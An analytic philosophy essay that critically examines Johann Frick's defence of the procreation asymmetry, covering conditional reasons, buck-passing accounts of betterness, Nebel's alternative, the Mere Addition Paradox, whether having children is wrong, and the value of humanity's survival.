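If all four options are available, I have a reason not to create M and a reason to create Y rather than X. Nothing about the children's well-being favors creating Y over creating nobody, or the reverse. Creating X would be acceptable if the only alternative were creating nobody, but here I could create Y instead.

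For a totalist, creating X is a gain of 40, creating Y is a gain of 90, and Y beats X by 50. On Frick's view, a reason corresponds to the difference of 50, but none corresponds to the gains of 40 and 90. The reason to prefer Y comes from comparing how well two lives satisfy their standards, and if I create nobody, there is no life to compare. Frick's view can look inconsistent, because if creating X and creating Y were each exactly as choiceworthy as creating nobody, they would have to be exactly as choiceworthy as each other. He is not committed to that, because he does not give each option a score.

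Frick contrasts this with a choice between helping two people who already exist. If I can give one of them a moderate benefit or the other a large one, I have a reason to give the large one. But I also have a reason to give each benefit for its own sake, so I should still give the moderate benefit if it were the only one I could give.

The principles do not explicitly cover a choice between creating two miserable lives, say at welfare levels of −30 and −60. The Threshold Requirement counts against both, and the Selection Requirement concerns only lives worth living. Frick presumably wants the reason against creating the worse life to be stronger, since he allows that failure comes in degrees. Otherwise he could not say which option to choose in the Actualist's Dilemma.

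### Why compare different people's standards?

The Selection Requirement depends on what it means to satisfy a standard to a higher degree. Suppose X has a congenital condition and could not have existed without it. X would have a wellbeing level of 40, the highest X could have. Y would have a level of 90, but could have had 100. If we measure satisfaction as a share of what is possible for each person, X's life satisfies its standard completely and Y's only to 90 percent. We would then have a reason to create X rather than Y, which is the wrong answer. If we extended the measure to animals, it would also favor creating a worm that does as well as a worm can over a person who does 99 percent as well as a person can.

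Frick holds that once we decide to create someone, we have reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible "in an absolute sense", not just relative to that person's limits. If a congenital illness makes a child's life mediocre, we have reason to regret this for the child's sake, even if the child could not have had a better life. Y's 90 therefore satisfies the standard better than X's 40, whatever X's limits are.

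This gives the right answer about X and Y, but it is less clear that there is always something to regret. A happy chicken lacks most of what makes a human life rich, yet it would be odd to regret this for the chicken's sake. Frick could reply that his principles are about people, but a congenital condition might also limit a person's life without making them suffer. If they could not have existed without the condition, regret for their sake may seem just as odd. Frick's claim is more plausible when the illness involves pain or frustration, which are bad for the child whether or not the child could have avoided them.

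It is also unclear why we should compare the two standards at all. If X's well-being would matter because of X, and Y's because of Y, it might seem more natural to say that neither takes precedence. Ranking the standards by how well each life would satisfy its own seems to treat them as interchangeable, and Frick complains that totalists treat people as interchangeable.

Frick answers that whichever child the woman has, she will have reason to want that child's life to go as well as possible, so by choosing Y she brings the world closer to the way she would ideally want it to be. Bykvist and Campbell object that if well-being has no upper limit, there is no ideal for the world to be close to. This problem seems manageable, because for any level L above 90 taken as the ideal, X's life falls short by L − 40 and Y's by L − 90, so Y's shortfall is always smaller by 50.

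Their stronger objection is that Frick's explanation also bears on whether to have a child at all. Suppose the woman should choose Y because Y's life would give her less to regret. If she has no child, no life falls short and she has nothing to regret, so she should prefer having no child to having Y, even though Y would be very happy. If she should instead choose Y because Y's life would give her more to be glad about, then she also has a reason to have Y rather than no child, which contradicts the second half of the asymmetry.

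Treating the reason to care as a wide-scope reason doesn't help. Suppose I have reason to want it to be true that, if I create someone, their life goes as well as possible in the absolute sense. No life will be that good, so by a rule parallel to Rule 2, I have reason to want not to create anyone. Bykvist and Campbell add that, on Frick's view, the happiness the person would have had gives me no reason to create them.

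Frick's best reply is that how far a life exceeds the threshold matters only when we compare it with another life. The masks fit this pattern, since the old one is good enough to climb with, the modern one is better, and neither is a reason to climb. But this is easy to explain for masks, which are useful only to someone who is going to climb. A happy life is good for the person who lives it, and a totalist will say this is why it differs from a mask.

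## What the view implies about outcomes, having children and human extinction

Frick also defends the evaluative form of the asymmetry, which is about what makes the world better or worse, and he thinks he has to. If one outcome is better than another, he argues, we must have some reason to bring it about instead of the other, because otherwise it is unclear what "better" could mean. On his view, a child's happiness gives us no reason to create the child, so it cannot make the world better either. Michael Tooley had held that a happy new life improves the world although nobody has a moral reason to create it, but Frick considers that combination untenable.

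### The trouble with a single ranking

Suppose I can have no child, a child at a well-being level of 40, or a different child at 80. Almost everyone agrees that the third outcome is better than the second, and the evaluative asymmetry adds that neither is better than having no child. Now make two common assumptions: that how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains, and that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. Then:

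1. Having no child is at least as good as having the child at 80.
2. Having the child at 80 is better than having the child at 40.
3. So having no child is better than having the child at 40.

This is odd, because 40 might be the best life any child of mine could have. The problem is also more general, because for any happy child there could be a happier one, say at 160. Having no child is at least as good as having that happier child, so it is better than having the child at 80. The same reasoning works at every level, so creating even the happiest person would make the world worse.

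One formal way to keep all of this consistent is to let a life at positive level *w* contribute −1/*w* to the value of the world, and having no child contribute 0. A life at 40 then contributes −0.025 and a life at 80 contributes −0.0125. However good a life is, its contribution stays below 0. Frick regards any such scheme as ad hoc, and it still implies that having any happy child makes the world worse.

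Totalists avoid the problem by rejecting the asymmetry, which leads them to the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level theorists subtract a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up the total. With a critical level of 20, a life at 5 contributes −15, so no number of such lives could outweigh a population of very happy people. But adding one miserable person at −100, who contributes −120, would then be better than adding ten people at 5, who together contribute −150. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this sort of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

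Frick instead holds that neither of two outcomes has to be better, even when they are not exactly equal. Neither Shakespeare nor Bach was the greater artist, but they were not exactly equal either, since a slightly less great Shakespeare would not automatically rank below Bach. Philosophers call such things "on a par". In unpublished work, Parfit proposed that populations of different sizes are only imprecisely comparable, which would often put them on a par. Frick objects that a difference in numbers isn't like the difference between literature and music. The proposal could also put adding a miserable person on a par with adding nobody, which contradicts the first half of the asymmetry.

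### Putting reasons first

To find a better basis for parity, Frick draws on T. M. Scanlon and A. C. Ewing, who explain value in terms of reasons. In Scanlon's account, the colors and technical mastery of a good painting give us reasons to admire it, and its goodness isn't a further reason. Frick applies this idea to outcomes in what he calls the "biconditional buck-passing view". On this view, one of two outcomes I could bring about is better if and only if, and because, I would have all-things-considered reason to choose it over the other if I were fully informed.

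Frick concludes that having a happy child is on a par with having no child, rather than exactly as good. If the two outcomes were exactly equally good, a slight improvement to one would give me a reason to choose it. But raising the child's well-being from 40 to 80 or 160 gives me no reason to have the child, and lowering it back to 40 gives me no reason not to, if that is the only child I could have. Being on a par is not transitive, so having the child at 80 can still be better than having the child at 40, even though both are on a par with having no child. Having a miserable child makes the outcome worse, because I have a reason not to create that child.

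This account of "better" makes the evaluative claims consistent, but it gives the asymmetry no new support. A totalist could accept the same account, hold that we have reason to create happy people, and conclude that happy lives improve the world.

Frick acknowledges that the account also needs more work, and he leaves open how it should handle reasons that differ from person to person. If I can save either my child or yours, I may have more reason to save mine, but if you were choosing, you would have more reason to save yours. It would be strange if the better outcome depended on which of us was choosing.

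### Nebel's alternative

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel defends the possibility that a miserable life is worse for the person created than never existing, although a happy life is not better for them than never existing. In his view, a happy life and nonexistence are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better for that person and they are not equally good.

Nebel uses conditional desire as his model. Suppose I want a beer tonight if I still feel like one. If I do still feel like one, having the beer satisfies the desire and not having it frustrates the desire. If I no longer feel like one, the desire is cancelled. Nebel argues that a rational person with this desire will, other things equal, prefer cancellation to frustration but need not prefer satisfaction to cancellation. If what is good for people is conditional in a similar way, never existing resembles cancellation,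 so it is better than a miserable life, which resembles frustration, but no worse than a happy life, which resembles satisfaction.

Nebel finds a similar pattern in early death. In one example, an asteroid may kill both a newly conceived human and a twenty-year-old, each of whom would otherwise live to eighty. If their futures would be happy, many people think death is worse for the twenty-year-old, although the newly conceived human loses twenty more years. If their futures would be miserable, death seems better for the newly conceived human because it prevents more suffering.

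Frick allows that existence can be good for a happy person, so he has to explain why this gives us no reason to create them. Nebel has less to explain because he denies that existence is better for them than nonexistence. But he must assume that a life can be compared with nonexistence, which Broome and others reject. Nebel says he wants to explain how the asymmetry could be true, and doubts that any argument would persuade people who don't already find it appealing. They can reply that a happy life is not like a beer, which is worth having only if you want one.

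### The Mere Addition Paradox

The reasons-first account also gives Frick an answer to Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. The well-being levels here are illustrative.

| Outcome | Original 10 billion people | Extra 10 billion people | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Never exist | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 100 | 40 | 1,400 billion | 70 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 1,600 billion | 80 |

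Many people judge that B is worse than A, that A+ is not worse than A, and that B is better than A+. Parfit (1996) explains that these judgments are inconsistent, because B cannot be worse than A if it is better than something that is not worse than A. He thought the first was easier to deny than the other two. But if we accept that B is better than A, we can add more people to B, level out the inequality, and repeat until we reach the Repugnant Conclusion.

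Frick accepts all three judgments when the two outcomes being compared are the only ones available. I should choose A over B, because the original people would each lose 20 in B and the happiness of the extra people gives me no reason to create them. I have no reason to prefer either A or A+, because the extra people have lives worth living and could not have done better than 40. I should choose B over A+, because the extra people would each gain 40 and the original people would each lose only 20.

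When all three outcomes are available, Frick first asks which one I should choose if the extra people are going to exist, and answers B. He then compares B with A and ranks A higher, so the full ranking is A > B > A+. A+ is now worse than A because the extra people have a complaint of injustice. They have 40 when they could have had 80, at a smaller loss to people who are much better off. When B was unavailable, the only way to avoid the inequality was for the extra people never to exist.

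So whether A is better than A+ depends on whether I could have chosen B. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two outcomes compare cannot depend on whether a third is available. Parfit thought it obvious that the comparison could not depend on what merely might have happened. Frick later wrote "Context-Dependent Betterness and the Mere Addition Paradox," a chapter in *Ethics and Existence*, a collection on Parfit's legacy.

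In the dissertation he defends this dependence with an example from Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless I throw a bystander, Peter, in front of it, which would paralyze him. Many people think I should let the five die. Now suppose I could also permissibly redirect the trolley so that it kills Peter instead of the five. Kamm argues that throwing him may then become permissible, because it harms him less than redirecting the trolley, which I could permissibly do, so an option I don't take can change how the other two compare.

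The example makes it plausible that reasons depend on the available options. It shows the same about betterness only if betterness follows from reasons, which Parfit would dispute. One could say instead that choosing A+ when B is available is unjust, but that A+ contains the same lives and is equally good whether or not B is available. Frick can answer that he counts the act as part of the outcome, so an injustice in how I bring A+ about makes A+ worse. I find this fairly persuasive for injustice, but less so as a general account of what makes the world better.

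Within any one choice, the rankings never form a cycle, so I always have an acceptable option. They do violate Path Independence, which requires the same result whether I choose from all the options at once or choose from some first and then compare the winners with the rest. If I start with A and B, A wins, and comparing A with A+ then leaves both acceptable, but choosing from all three at once leaves only A. The rankings still satisfy a weaker condition, Property α, on which an acceptable option stays acceptable when others are removed. *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations* argues that Property α is a suitable framework for rankings that depend on the options.

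Sequences of choices are harder for Frick's view to handle. Suppose I move from A to A+ when B is unavailable, and B later becomes available. The extra people now exist, so I should move to B, although I should have chosen A over B at the start. Repeating these steps could lead to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Frick can reply that if I foresee the second step, B is already an option and I should stay at A. But if I don't foresee it, each step is still permissible or required when I take it.

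Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that "better than" can fail to be transitive even if values never change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. He explores the hypothesis that this explains all the alleged counterexamples to transitivity, including the Repugnant Conclusion. If so, the three judgments about A, A+ and B would not by themselves show that value depends on which options are available.

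Denying value to happy lives also doesn't solve the underlying problem of trading quality against quantity. Suppose a trillion people will exist whatever I do, and I can either give 10 billion of them 99 units of well-being each or give all of them one unit each. The first option adds 990 billion units and the second adds 1,000 billion. Anyone who finds it repugnant that tiny benefits to enough people could outweigh large benefits to fewer people faces the same difficulty here, and the asymmetry doesn't help because the choice doesn't affect who exists.

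The problem also returns when we choose between entirely different future populations. If the alternatives are 10 billion people at 100 and a trillion other people at 1, nobody in the larger population is worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Selection Requirement requires me to create the happier of two possible people, but it doesn't cover choices between groups of different sizes. We could extend it to favor the group with the higher average, but it would then favor creating one person at 101 over 10 billion at 100.

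### Is it wrong to have children?

Some critics argue that the asymmetry makes it wrong, other things equal, to have any child. Every life contains some bad things, which count against creating it. If the good things don't count in favor, the balance is always against having the child.

Frick replies that the asymmetry is about whole lives. On his view, the good things in a life give us no reason to create it, but they can still cancel the reasons that the bad things would otherwise give us against creating it. He compares this to a tennis professional deciding whether to play an amateur. Losing would be humiliating and winning would bring no glory. The professional will certainly lose some points, but this is no reason to refuse as long as he wins enough points to win the match. If he has another reason to play, such as raising money for charity, he should play.

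McMahan considered this reply and found it "strikingly ad hoc". When we help existing people, good things both cancel bad ones and give us reasons of their own, so the reply needs to explain why good things would do nothing more than cancel bad ones when we create someone. Frick answers that this follows from his account of conditional reasons, so he doesn't need to assume it separately. That is fair, but it makes the strength of the reply depend on the strength of that account.

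The tennis example also assumes that a lost point matters only because it might lead to losing the match. But a migraine is bad for the person who has it, even if their life is wonderful. Frick's principles give me a reason to have the same child without migraines if I can. He can deny that the migraines also count against having the child at all only if the standard for creating people applies to whole lives, and a critic may ask why it should.

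Any child might also turn out to be miserable. On Frick's view, people have no moral reason to create a happy child but strong reason to avoid creating a miserable one. Frick points out that parents have weighty reasons of their own for wanting children. He thinks they can also justify the risk to a child who could have escaped the condition that makes its life miserable, since that child had a good chance of a happy life.

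Parents can't appeal to the child's own chance of happiness if the child could not have existed without the condition that makes it suffer. Frick imagines that one sperm in a thousand would produce a child with the condition. That child never had a 999 in 1,000 chance of happiness, because the happy child would have been someone else. Frick therefore turns to Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is permissible if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. He discounts the child's complaint by the tiny probability that this particular child would exist and suffer, and weighs it against the certain burden that a ban on procreation would place on would-be parents.

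At that rate, a million births would produce about a thousand miserable people. A totalist can weigh their suffering against the happiness of the other 999,000, but Frick has to rely on the interests of parents and on discounting each complaint separately. Readers who think near-certain suffering should count in full, whoever turns out to suffer it, will not accept this defense.

### The survival of humanity

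Many people think it would be terrible if humanity died out early, and philosophers often explain this by pointing to the happy people who would never live. Frick cannot use that explanation. James Lenman, who also accepts the asymmetry, argued in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that, impersonally speaking, it does not matter when humanity ends. He notes that we don't think the world would be better with more white rhinos in each generation, and he sees no reason to think it would be better with more generations of them.

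Frick answers that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) because of capacities such as language, moral thought, art and science. The right response to this kind of value is often to preserve something, not to multiply it. People who want an endangered language to survive need not want as many speakers as possible. Lenman also remarks that we hardly regret the absence of jazz from the sixteenth century. Frick agrees that we need not regret the absence of humans from the age of the dinosaurs, but thinks that valuing something that already exists involves wanting it to continue. He developed the argument in a later article, *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups it with G. A. Cohen's work as "conservative valuing".

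This is a good answer to Lenman, since we do care about languages and species in this way. But it supports only part of what many people believe about extinction. A stable population of a few million with a rich culture might preserve humanity as well as one of 10 billion, and the happiness of everyone else who could have lived would not count. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, challenges this part of the view, objecting to the assumption that possible people have no claim to be brought into existence.

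It is also unclear what we should preserve. Frick imagines generations that each lay eggs and vanish before their children hatch, so that nobody knows anything about earlier people. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we value about humanity is lost. *‘Humanity’* observes that this makes humanity seem almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people who belong to it. That is in some tension with his complaint that totalists value people for their contribution to something abstract. He can reply that he is describing an additional reason, and that we should still care about each existing person for their own sake.

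Frick's use of contractualism raises a related difficulty. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that contractualists can object to extinction because of the suffering, death and psychological trauma it would cause existing people, but not because of the loss of rational life and civilization. Frick therefore has to treat contractualism as only part of morality. That is a reasonable position, but he must then explain how to weigh humanity's final value against people's complaints.

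Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last generations, and that impartial reasons will probably come to favor earlier extinction. Frick accepts that if future lives would not be worth living, this would outweigh or silence the reason to continue the species. Otherwise, his view implies that if only a few couples remained, they would have a moral reason to have children. This is compatible with the asymmetry because the reason would come from the value of humanity, not from the children's happiness.
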